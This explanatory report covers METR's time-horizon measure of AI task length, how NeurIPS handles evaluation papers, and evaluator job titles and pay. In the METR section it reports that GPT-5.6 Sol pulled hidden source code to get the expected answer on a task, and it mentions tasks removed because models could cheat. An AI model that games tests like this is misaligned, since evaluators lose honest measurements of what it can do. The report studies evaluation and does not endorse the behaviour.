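METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task falls smoothly as the task gets longer:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

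Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *h* and β are numbers that METR fits separately for each model. If *t* equals *h*, the part inside σ is zero and the probability is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. β sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task's length doubles.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6. A 240-minute task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the value inside σ is 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^1.2), or about 23%. On a 15-minute task it would be about 77%, and it would reach 80% on a 12-minute task. METR also publishes this 80% horizon, which is usually several times shorter than the 50% one.

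A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks near its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The 2025 study

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks from three suites. Sixty-six were single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a suite of software tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. The last seven were eight-hour machine learning problems from RE-Bench.

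The people who attempted the tasks, whom METR calls baseliners, had an average of about five years of relevant experience. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 timed attempts. On the two suites of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR measured a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that had no baseline.

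Kwa and colleagues then ran 12 leading models released from 2019 to 2025 on the tasks, about eight times each. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

The research contribution was the unit, human time, and the curve. GPT-2 scores zero on a benchmark hard enough for o3, and a benchmark that GPT-2 can attempt is far too easy for o3, so ordinary scores can't show how far apart the two models are. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both models on one scale. Kwa and colleagues credit Richard Ngo with proposing the idea in 2023. They adapted the curve from item response theory, a method in psychological testing that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers, but replaced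 the estimated difficulty with measured human time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper on the same data, describes human time as a common currency for very different tasks and takes the clear trend as a sign that the measure captures something real.

Other people can use this part of the work without METR's tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied it to another benchmark, using language models' estimates of how long people would take, and found that horizons doubled every 4.8 months. But METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, which helps keep the answers out of training data, so another team that wants its own measurement has to build its own suite.

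### How long tasks limit the measurement

METR calculates its error bars by resampling. It draws a random set of task families, then tasks within them, then runs of each task, and fits the curve again. It repeats this thousands of times to see how much the horizon varies. If only a few tasks are near a model's horizon, the estimate varies widely depending on which of them are drawn. Running the model more often on the same tasks does little to reduce this variation.

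In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes under the old suite, with a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268, and 320 minutes under the new one, with an interval of 170 to 729. METR used the same formula, and its move to different evaluation software had a relatively small effect, so most of the gain in precision came from the change in tasks.

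METR also had to repair many tasks as it enlarged the suite. It updated 53 tasks and removed 15, generally because the description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat. It added 73 HCAST tasks that were not in the first study but had since passed quality checks. METR had measured human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) count 29% of all tasks in the revised suite as lacking usable human baselines, up from about 12% in the original study.

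By February 2026 the suite was running out of hard tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but does not take the 12 hours literally. METR's progress report from that month notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

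METR added much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that models are still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's chart had by then shown horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

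At that rate the horizon grows about eightfold in a year, and the tasks used to measure it have to get longer too. Getting two successful baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, more than all the baselines in the 2025 study. If about half of the attempts failed, as they did on that study's longer suites, METR would need nearly 200 attempts to get 100 successes. Money is only part of the difficulty. METR says that some tasks have no human completion time because no baseliner chose to try them or nobody who tried succeeded.

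Measuring very high reliability also depends on building tasks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are harder to design and time. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result, since two faulty graders in a hundred tasks are enough to keep a perfect model below 99%.

Even with the suite finished, METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each new model. The roughly 1,000 runs should take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. Models have so far been little help with the design. Newsroom America reports that in the November study METR asked them to propose new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the proposals useful.

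### Is the curve right?

In March, METR (2026) examined how much its own choices affected the results. It had just corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered some of them by 20%. Its estimates for the other main sources of uncertainty were as follows.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
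| The shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
| Including public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them, usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower for leading models, though anything from 0 to 60% is possible |

The fitted curve can give a model a shorter time horizon when its results improve. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because the formula makes failure on a very short task almost impossible. When a model does fail one, the fit can only account for it by making the whole curve shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. METR also tried 11 other ways of fitting the data, and the resulting horizons for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5.

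Nguyen and Fithian object to the straight line in the formula, which gives every doubling of human time the same effect on difficulty. They let the data determine the curve's shape and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding makes it harder to say how much a model has improved when its horizon doubles.

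Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has been shown to have a constant unit, in the way that a degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature. For example, nobody has shown that each doubling of METR's time horizon is the same amount of improvement.

Better theory is the main remedy. Nguyen and Fithian improved the estimates using only METR's existing data. More tasks of 2 to 30 minutes would still be useful, because they could show whether the flat stretch holds for models in general or only appears in this suite.

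### Whose time, and how well measured?

The human times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. With this much noise, METR has probably overestimated the length of many of the tasks that look longest, which inflates the best models' horizons.

Another error has the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR averages only the successful attempts. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the average is too short, and accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%. The two errors may partly cancel out, though nobody has measured both together. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. Kwa and colleagues were also more confident in the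 trend than in any single horizon, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises the estimate for all models at once.

One possible bias could also affect the trend. If stronger baseliners attempted the harder tasks, METR's long tasks would look shorter than they are relative to its short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data. The remedy is otherwise mostly building work. More people have to attempt more of the long tasks, and METR has to pay them whether or not they finish.

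Even with more baselines, METR would still have to decide which people to time. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the people who maintained it. METR responds that its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would be faster. That definition is reasonable, but it needs to be stated wherever the number appears, and when a chart is widely shared it often won't be.

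### Which tasks, and do they resemble work?

METR considers the choice of tasks its largest source of uncertainty. Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours on METR's suite and about 38 hours on WeirdML's. Some of that gap may come from the estimated human times, but METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The revised suite changed the trend as well as the individual estimates. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, and METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. It acknowledged that it had no rigid rule for choosing them and that the exercise had shown the importance of defining the population of tasks it wants to measure. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the error bars, but without that definition it would still be unclear exactly what the estimates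 measure. Defining the population is the step from concept to explicit definition that Wallach and colleagues found evaluators skipping.

Cheating adds a similar problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Careful builders can block some of these routes with tighter containers. But METR also has to decide how to score a run when it catches the model cheating, and the design of the tasks doesn't determine that.

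The most serious criticism is that success on METR's tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted these METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, instead of using METR's direct measurements. Part of the gap may therefore come from the conversion, though a factor of 33 is a lot to explain that way. Hong (2026) gives further evidence for the criticism in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

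METR has conceded much of this from the start. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. METR later found that performance was substantially lower when people judged the results as a whole than when automatic tests scored them. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's daily work. In November it added open-ended tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these than on coding. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change and was not surprised by the weakness.

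Answering this criticism properly will take both theory and building. METR can do about 1,000 runs per model because programs do most of the marking, but messy work rarely has a test suite, so people would have to mark it. Experts often disagree, as they did over the research proposals in *TASTE*. Somebody has to work out how to get dependable marks from experts who disagree, and then pay for enough of their time to mark the runs.

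## NeurIPS: how a conference track classifies evaluation papers

METR can post new measurements on its website at any time, but academics who build evaluations usually need peer-reviewed papers. In machine learning, the papers that count most appear at a few large conferences. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is one of the most prestigious. It dates from 1987 and, by its own count, had about 26,000 registrations in 2025.

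A NeurIPS paper helps in hiring partly because reviewers have already assessed the work. The conference rejects about three of every four submissions, so a hiring committee that can't follow an applicant's research in detail still learns something from the acceptance. It is hard to document how much weight employers give acceptances, but institutions do advertise them. MCML (2026), a machine learning centre in Munich, announced that its researchers had 110 papers at that year's conference. What NeurIPS accepts therefore affects which projects a young researcher can take on without hurting their job prospects.

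### Why NeurIPS opened a separate track

Until 2021, evaluation papers competed directly with papers on new algorithms, and few got in. Vanschoren and Yeung reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* that NeurIPS had recently accepted fewer than five papers a year focused on new datasets, and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. The conference accepted 1,899 papers in 2020, according to Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, so the two kinds together made up less than 1%.

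Vanschoren and Yeung blamed this partly on reviewing guidelines that suited algorithms. Researchers with a new algorithm could win over reviewers with a record score on a popular benchmark, but those with a better benchmark had no such score to report. Evaluations on less familiar but more realistic data were also harder to publish and "consequently devalued". Double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, is often impossible for a dataset that sits on its makers' public website. Datasets also need checks that algorithms don't, including checks on how people collected the data, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available.

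The announcement opens with a point from Sambasivan and colleagues, who had interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States. Their 2021 paper takes its title from one of the interviews: "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work". Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which neglected data causes problems much later in a project. They mostly built applied systems in areas such as health, and a neglected training set differs from an unpublishable benchmark, but the complaint about credit is similar. The new track did not end that complaint. Three years later Wei, who has made two fairly popular evals, still thought that such work is "usually not rewarded as much as modeling work".

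### How selective the track has been

Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* that the track received 484 papers in its first year and accepted 174. The table compares it with the main track since then. The track's figures come from its organisers and the conference's fact sheets, and most of the main track's come from Paper Copilot.

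| Year | Track submissions | Track acceptance | Main-track submissions | Main-track acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 36.0% | 9,122 | 25.6% |
| 2022 | 447 | 36.5% | 10,411 | 25.7% |
| 2023 | 987 | 32.6% | 12,343 | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 25.3% | 15,671 | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | No figure | 21,575 | 24.5% |

The 2022 row uses the submission count NeurIPS (2022) gave at the time. The fact sheet NeurIPS issued a year later lists 487 submissions for 2022, which would lower the acceptance rate to about 33%.

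For three years, the new track was noticeably easier to get into. The gap in acceptance rates closed in 2024, and NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) presents this as a first step towards holding both tracks to the same standard. Equal acceptance rates are weak evidence of equal standards, because they also depend on how good the submissions are. In 2025, submissions grew by 10% in the new track and 38% in the main track. The chairs took the slower growth as a sign of maturity, but another possible reason is that authors no longer had better odds there.

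The chairs also found it hard to judge datasets by the main track's methods. A dataset is rarely "technically incorrect" the way a proof or an algorithm can be, and reviewers disagree about whether a dataset for a small field is worth as much as one for a popular problem. The chairs thought this made scores higher and closer together than in the main track. They asked senior reviewers to rank the papers they oversaw and to explain in writing the merits of any paper below the track's average score.

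Later, 851 authors and 155 of the track's 2,680 reviewers answered a survey, which NeurIPS published under the heading *From Art to Science in AI Evaluations*. Fifty-eight percent of authors thought that new requirements for hosting and describing data had made reviews fairer or more thorough. Another 25% wanted better reviews, and one of their complaints was that reviewers cared more about new methods than about practical impact, which is close to the problem the track had set out to solve four years earlier. Among the reviewers, 11% had judged papers without looking at the datasets. The reviewers who replied may not be typical, but a builder whose main achievement is 500 carefully checked tasks has some reason to worry that reviewers won't look at them.

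### From Datasets and Benchmarks to Evaluations and Datasets

For the 2026 conference, NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track Evaluations & Datasets and described evaluation as "a scientific object of study". It defines evaluation as whatever people use to make claims about how AI systems perform, including benchmarks, user studies, simulators, red-teaming and metrics. The track's name no longer mentions benchmarks because they are one kind of evaluation, but they remain in scope.

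Authors can now submit a paper whose main contribution is to criticise, redesign or stress-test an existing evaluation. Negative results are welcome, and a paper does not have to "beat a baseline" (score higher than an existing method). Researchers who submit a dataset must now also state which claims about AI systems their data can support, under what assumptions and within what limits. A team that releases a large dataset without saying what problem it addresses is unlikely to get full consideration.

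The track also changed its rules on anonymity and code. In 2025 it used single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote a paper, and required code for datasets and benchmarks (NeurIPS, 2025). The 2026 call from NeurIPS makes double-blind review the default, except for datasets that authors cannot anonymise. It requires code at submission only when the main contribution is a reusable executable artifact, such as a benchmark suite, data generator or software tool. Someone who proposes a statistical method or reports a negative result can leave the code out if reviewers can assess the claims without it.

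The change is smaller than the new name suggests, because Vanschoren and Yeung had already invited dataset audits and work on evaluation methods in 2021. The requirement to state claims probably matters more to builders, because it addresses the lack of validity evidence that Bean and colleagues found in many benchmark papers. Whether it helps depends on how strictly reviewers apply it.

Authors must still choose between this track and the main one, and NeurIPS (2026) tells them to choose based on their main contribution. Suppose a team tests language models on legal work, using new stress tests and lawyers' assessments. The paper belongs in Evaluations & Datasets if its main contribution is the tests and findings, but in the main track if they mainly serve to justify a new model adapted to law. Authors cannot switch tracks after submitting, and a paper in an unsuitable track may be rejected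 without review.

*Fairness Through Awareness*, a heavily theoretical paper from 2011, defines a form of fairness between individuals and offers an algorithm for improving it. NeurIPS uses it as a worked example and would put it in Evaluations & Datasets because the definition is the main contribution. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images, would go there too. So the tracks do not separate research from engineering. A theorist who defines a measure and a programmer who builds the software to compute it would both submit to Evaluations & Datasets.

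Authors were due to receive decisions on 24 September 2026. Submission and acceptance totals for the renamed track do not seem to be public yet, and few reactions to the new name have been published, so the written rules are the best guide to what the renaming changed.

### Three imagined submissions

NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge every paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality, but to interpret these criteria according to the kind of contribution. Three hypothetical papers show how this works.

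Suppose a team submits a new benchmark of 300 tasks in which an agent must repair a hospital's billing software. The team does not need a model that does well on the tasks. Reviewers look at how it designed and selected them, and whether another team could run the benchmark from the paper's description. The team must also make a claim, for example that the scores show how well agents repair billing systems they have never seen, and say where that claim stops holding. If it says only that the tasks are new and difficult, reviewers have good grounds to reject the paper.

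The team must host its data where it will remain available and include a machine-readable description. The call for papers requires code for a benchmark suite, but the reviewing guidelines for benchmarks only strongly encourage it and let authors justify leaving it out, so a cautious team would submit it.

The track accommodates private tasks less easily. Researchers may withhold some tasks, but the part they release should be the paper's main contribution. A mostly private suite like METR's would fit this rule poorly. METR could still submit its curve as a new method, but it would get little credit for the private tasks as a dataset, even though they took much of the work.

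*An audit of an old benchmark.* A second team rereads 200 tasks from a five-year-old benchmark and finds that 50 are broken. This paper benefits most from the 2026 wording, which gives audits their own category. The team does not have to follow the data-hosting rules unless it introduces new data, and code is optional if reviewers can check the findings without it. Reviewers are supposed to look for systematic analysis and some insight into how far people can trust existing evaluations, so a bare list of 50 faults might not be enough. The paper would be stronger if the team sorted the faults by cause, estimated how many it had missed and showed whether repairing the tasks changes which model ranks first. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro would probably have met much of this standard.

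An audit that tries to reproduce a published result may also fit the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), which became an official NeurIPS track that year and accepted 16 papers.

A third team has written an evaluation harness that runs existing benchmarks ten times as fast and produces the same scores. Reviewers judge it largely by engineering standards: whether it is robust, whether it is more than a demonstration, and whether strangers could install and extend it from the documentation. Code is compulsory in most cases, and reviewers should reject a paper without it unless the team has a convincing reason for leaving it out. If the project is already public, the team has to prepare an anonymous copy.

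Originality is the main difficulty, because the design or workflow has to go meaningfully beyond existing tools. The team must also explain how it improves evaluation, and speed alone might not satisfy a sceptical reviewer. The team has a better case if it shows that evaluators can now run a test ten times in the time one run used to take, and so measure the random variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found in agents' scores. That gives reviewers a reason to care about the same software as a contribution to evaluation.

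Maintenance fits these rules less well than any of the three. A team that spends two years after publication answering bug reports and repairing tasks earns no further publication credit unless it turns the repairs into another paper. Refinements of existing evaluations are in scope, but the new paper would need to show something beyond the fact that the repairs work.

### Credit of its own, or a lesser category

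The best argument for a separate track is the number of papers it has published. NeurIPS accepted roughly 15 dataset and benchmarking papers a year before the track existed, 174 in the track's first year, and about 460 in 2024. The number of papers accepted to the main track grew by only 23% between 2020 and 2021, so growth in the field does not explain the initial jump. Some of these papers would otherwise have appeared elsewhere, and the later growth partly reflects the rise of language models. Even so, the separate standards seem to have let in a good deal of work that the old ones kept out.

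Since 2022 the track's papers have also shared the main track's proceedings and poster sessions, so a list of publications may not distinguish them. In its headline count, MCML divides its 110 papers into 94 "Main" and 16 workshop papers, with no separate figure for evaluation, though it may have had no papers in that track.

The less favourable reading is that a separate track marks its papers as ones to take less seriously. When the proceedings merged, NeurIPS said it would still label papers from the Datasets and Benchmarks track. Anyone inclined to discount those papers could cite the track's higher acceptance rates in its first three years.

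The 2026 scope may also move work out of the main track. NeurIPS says the broader definition suits papers that researchers previously submitted there, and *Fairness Through Awareness* is an example of this kind of paper. Unless hiring committees treat the tracks as equal, researchers who study evaluation methods could lose some standing because of a change meant to recognise their subject. The evidence for equal treatment is stronger than the evidence against it, because it rests on hundreds of published papers, but those papers show only that the work gets published, not how much people respect it.

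Awards are one sign of respect. The track gave two best-paper awards of its own in 2021 (NeurIPS, 2022), and NeurIPS (2023) again announced two awards for it alongside those for the main track. In 2025 one of the conference's four best papers came from the track. It appears to be *Artificial Hivemind*, which studies how similar language models' answers are. One award in four is more than the track's share of that year's submissions, which was only about 8% of the total across the two tracks, but a single prize could easily be luck.

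No one seems to have published a comparison of citations between the two tracks, and such a comparison would be difficult to interpret. People cite a benchmark whenever they use it, so a high count may reflect convenience more than admiration. Citation counts also depend heavily on the topic. Wei's benchmark of medical tissue images received only 40 citations, which Wei considered unsurprising for such a specialised subject.

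Wei considers an eval successful if breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it. NeurIPS reviewers can ask whether a tool has the potential for wide adoption, but most of the work of getting people to adopt it comes after their decision, so acceptance doesn't settle much by Wei's measure. Some of what makes an eval popular also has little to do with the science of measurement. Wei advises makers to report a single number, keep the test easy to run, and offer to run it on other people's models. BIG-Bench, a very large collection of language tasks, provided a lot of useful information, but Wei thinks it never caught on because it was inconvenient to run.

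Evidence on hiring is thinner still. Wu's *The Value of Benchmarks, Market Mispricing, and the Ability to Frame Questions* includes part of a private chat with an anonymous friend who trains large models at Carnegie Mellon University. The friend believed that most people in industry do not consider benchmarking serious work, since "even students on campus" can do it, and that companies rank the initial training of models above everything else. This is the impression of one person, who joked that no company wanted to hire them, and it concerns benchmarking in general, not the NeurIPS track.

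Wu disagreed about the value of benchmarks but offered a plausible reason for the preference. Much of what people learn by training a large model is in logs and failed runs that outsiders never see, and companies can easily match that experience to a job. A benchmark paper is public, and it can look as if its makers only wrote some questions and ran a few models. Wu advises people who build benchmarks to have something besides the paper to show an employer, such as infrastructure that several teams still use.

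## Job titles, pay and promotion for people who build evaluations

Promotion for evaluators usually depends on the employer's job ladder, a series of levels that each have a pay range and a list of expectations. To move up, people normally have to show that they already work at the next level. For example, the British government's AI Security Institute listed five levels for its *Misuse Red Team* in an advertisement that closed in September 2026, with pay rising from £65,000 at the bottom of Level 3 to £145,000 at Level 7.

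Many employers have separate career ladders for research scientists and research engineers, so the same work can help one person's promotion more than another's. Suppose someone working on the bug test discovers that containers are running out of memory and fixes the problem. An engineer can present the fix as evidence that they made a system reliable. A scientist would probably have to turn it into a finding, as Anthropic's team did when it measured how memory limits change scores on Terminal-Bench.

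### How the two ladders usually differ

Piskala (2026), in *The AI Roles Continuum*, compares these jobs at several large AI employers. The usual differences are roughly as follows.

| | Research scientist | Research engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Usually a PhD and a strong publication record | Excellent coding; a master's degree or industry experience can replace a PhD |
| Evidence for promotion | Papers or patents | Reliable systems and good code |
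| Authorship | Publishing is the main output | Sometimes a co-author |
| Projects | Proposes new methods and designs the experiments | Makes the experiments run at scale, and often contributes ideas |

Piskala argues that large models have removed the old divide between research and engineering, because working on them requires some of both. Piskala's comparison of the two jobs suggests that the divide is only partly gone, since publishing is still central for scientists but optional for engineers. Scientists may also have higher rank or pay, according to Piskala. The paper relies on public job descriptions and company pages, which Piskala admits can be aspirational, and it does not measure whether mixed roles produce better results.

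Apollo's January 2024 starter guide is more specific to evals. For engineers, the core skill is getting a language model to do particular things through prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding. They also need to know the basics of experimental design and be able to connect programs to models, manage data, plot results, build tools for colleagues and run the computers. Apollo thought a scientist would almost certainly need to be a competent research engineer too, though with less emphasis on pure software design. Scientists need more skill in experimental design, a clear idea of which experiments matter and why, and the ability to write for colleagues, regulators and the public.

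In Apollo's version, the scientist's job is mostly the engineer's job with some additions. According to the guide, most skilled evaluators are decent at both jobs, and people often move between them. Where this is true, a career ladder that makes people choose one role when they are hired will fit the work badly.

### METR's merged application

METR has several times changed how it divides these jobs. Around 2024 it advertised separately for research engineers and research scientists. The engineers would write tasks that could show whether a model was dangerous, test elicitation methods, run evaluations, improve the tools, and work with "evaluation science researchers" on a robust procedure. The scientists would decide which abilities to evaluate and plan the experiments, but METR also wanted them to carry out the experiments quickly and know where to look for bugs.

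METR asked its scientists, among other things, whether anyone could design a continuous scale of task difficulty. The time horizon later provided something like this, using the kind of tasks METR asked its engineers to write.

In March 2026 METR merged its applications for researchers into a single post, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Some AI organisations use the title "member of technical staff" for both scientists and engineers. The merger was a modest change, because two of the three kinds of post already had "Research Engineer/Scientist" in their titles. The third was for research stream leads, who each run one line of research.

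The merged post still had a separate list of skills for each kind of work:

- *Research science.* Knowing the literature, noticing subtle flaws in a method, making progress on badly posed questions and writing great papers.
- *Research execution.* Working fast on experiments that nobody has done before, and recognising what tends to succeed.
- *Software engineering.* Balancing quick prototypes with systems that last, and setting standards for code across the organisation.
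- *Research management.* Setting an agenda, hiring and developing researchers, and judging their work. METR asked for this only from stream leads.

METR did not expect every researcher to have all of these skills, and it said narrowly focused researchers would do little software engineering. Leading a stream was still a distinct job. METR still had to decide which job to offer each applicant, although applicants no longer had to choose one when they applied.

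By June, METR (2026) had shortened the title to "Member of Technical Staff" and was hiring mainly for evaluation execution, which meant running its current evaluations on the latest models, improving those evaluations and building the infrastructure they share. It had removed the lists for research science and management, and said the work relied much more on execution and engineering "as opposed to research science".

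In August METR advertised a job called *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. People in this job connect models to scaffolds, run them on tasks, check the results, and write up what they mean for companies and regulators. METR required strong software engineering, speed and attention to detail. It listed research taste as "nice to have", and described it as good intuitions about which plots are informative and which analyses are worth running.

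METR's reason was that it wanted evaluations to have a formal place in regulation but could not yet run them with the scale, speed and reliability this would require. Much of this work is routine testing in the OECD's sense, but METR gave the people who do it the same title as its researchers and advertised the same pay in August as in June.

The shared title did not cover everyone who works on evaluations. METR also advertised for a Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer to manage the servers, which run many thousands of containers at once. The job includes carrying out researchers' requests, controlling costs, and some office IT, such as setting up accounts for new staff. METR's titles now roughly separate people who handle evaluation results from people who maintain the platform, though the division is a little blurred because server settings can change a score.

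### What METR's pay ranges show

The table gives the base salaries METR advertised. The dates matter because METR raised its ranges during 2026.

| Post | Date | Annual base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Research scientist | About 2024 | $158,000–365,000 |
| Research engineer | About 2024 | $180,000–420,000 |
| Member of Technical Staff, Research | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 |
| Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer | Spring 2026 | $257,795–340,934 |
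| Member of Technical Staff, mainly evaluation execution | June 2026 | $285,548–503,116 |
| Cloud Evals Infrastructure Engineer | June 2026 | $285,548–428,581 |
| Platform Engineer, Application Security | October 2026 | $328,000–579,000 |

In 2024, both ends of METR's pay range for engineers were about 14–15% higher than for its scientists. The engineers' post did not give them more say over the research, so the gap more likely reflects competition with technology companies for good programmers than higher status. METR advertised the highest pay ceiling of that period, $555,000, for a manager of evaluation production.

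The merger barely affected pay either. In late 2025, METR offered $257,795 to $450,885 in a joint post for senior engineers and scientists, and $250,000 to $450,000 for stream leads. The merged range was also $250,000 to $450,000.

Comparing pay for infrastructure engineers and researchers can be misleading if the job posts are from different dates. In the spring, METR offered infrastructure engineers at most $340,934, about $109,000 less than the maximum for researchers. By June the two jobs had the same minimum, and the gap between the maximums had shrunk to about $75,000. Comparing the researchers' June maximum with the engineers' spring maximum gives a gap of $162,000, which may never have existed at any one time.

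Some of the remaining gap could reflect status. METR said it might pay "very experienced and exceptional researchers" much more than the stated range, and made no such offer to infrastructure engineers. Some of the gap could also reflect competition from AI companies for the same researchers. The advertisements don't show whether either explanation is right, or where in the range anyone's salary falls.

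Security is the clearest case where higher pay need not mean higher status. METR's evaluations let unreleased models run code that nobody has checked, sometimes for days. In *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, METR asked for someone with at least seven years' experience to build the barriers that contain these models and to fix weaknesses in its systems. Both ends of the salary range are about 15% above those for evaluation execution. METR does not explain the difference, but because it is uniform, it looks like an adjustment for the security market, where banks and technology companies want the same people.

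Demand for engineers can also rise without changing who chooses the questions. Summarising a 2026 interview with Rohin Shah, head of Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, Wiblin reports that demand for software engineering is growing relative to machine learning research, though research taste still matters. METR's hiring that summer followed a similar pattern.

### Apollo Research: nearly the same job under a new title

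Apollo Research's two jobs came closer than METR's to differing only in title. In October 2025, Apollo took applications for both through one post, *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* (2025). It would offer successful candidates "either a RS or RE role", depending on their preference and strengths. Both roles paid £100,000 to £200,000 and required no formal qualifications.

The next month, Apollo Research's *Evaluations Engineer* (2025) advertised for someone to run "evaluation campaigns", the tests Apollo gives unreleased models, about once every two weeks. Each campaign has thousands of runs in hundreds of environments. The engineer reads the transcripts with help from language models, looks for behaviour nobody has seen before, runs follow-up experiments, discusses the evidence with the developer, and automates as much of this as possible. Finding unknown behaviour and testing explanations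 for it is research by the OECD's criteria, even though the job title is "engineer".

By February 2026 Apollo was advertising almost the same job under the title *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)*. The pay and the five main requirements, including production-quality Python and a habit of improving workflows, were the same as before. The new version put a little more emphasis on designing test environments and dropped the duty to develop a long-term vision for the pipeline.

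Apollo did not say why it changed the title. It may have hoped to attract people who would skip an advertisement for an engineer, or it may have thought the new title more accurate. Apollo has not published application figures from before and after the change, which would help show whether the label matters in recruitment.

At the same time, Apollo used the joint title for a rather different job, *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, in the research programme on the causes of scheming that it had announced in January. Useful skills included reinforcement learning, mathematical modelling (perhaps learned in statistical physics) and turning vague concepts into experiments, though Apollo did not expect one person to have them all. This job also paid £100,000 to £200,000, as did a post for a *Backend Software Engineer (Research team)*. The equal ranges are a good sign for engineers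 at Apollo, but they are so wide that two people in the same job could have very different salaries.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute

According to Piskala, all of Anthropic's technical staff share the title "Member of Technical Staff". But Anthropic still advertises for research engineers, so an applicant's title once hired may differ from the one advertised.

Engineers in Anthropic's job post *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* design new evaluation methods, lead the design of the company's evaluation platform, and keep tests running while a model is still in training. They also set standards for other teams and contribute to publications. Anthropic asked for a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, and counted a background in psychometrics as an advantage. In a spring 2026 version of the post, Anthropic wanted engineers to turn vague notions of "intelligence"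 into metrics it could defend, so their job included deciding what a test should measure.

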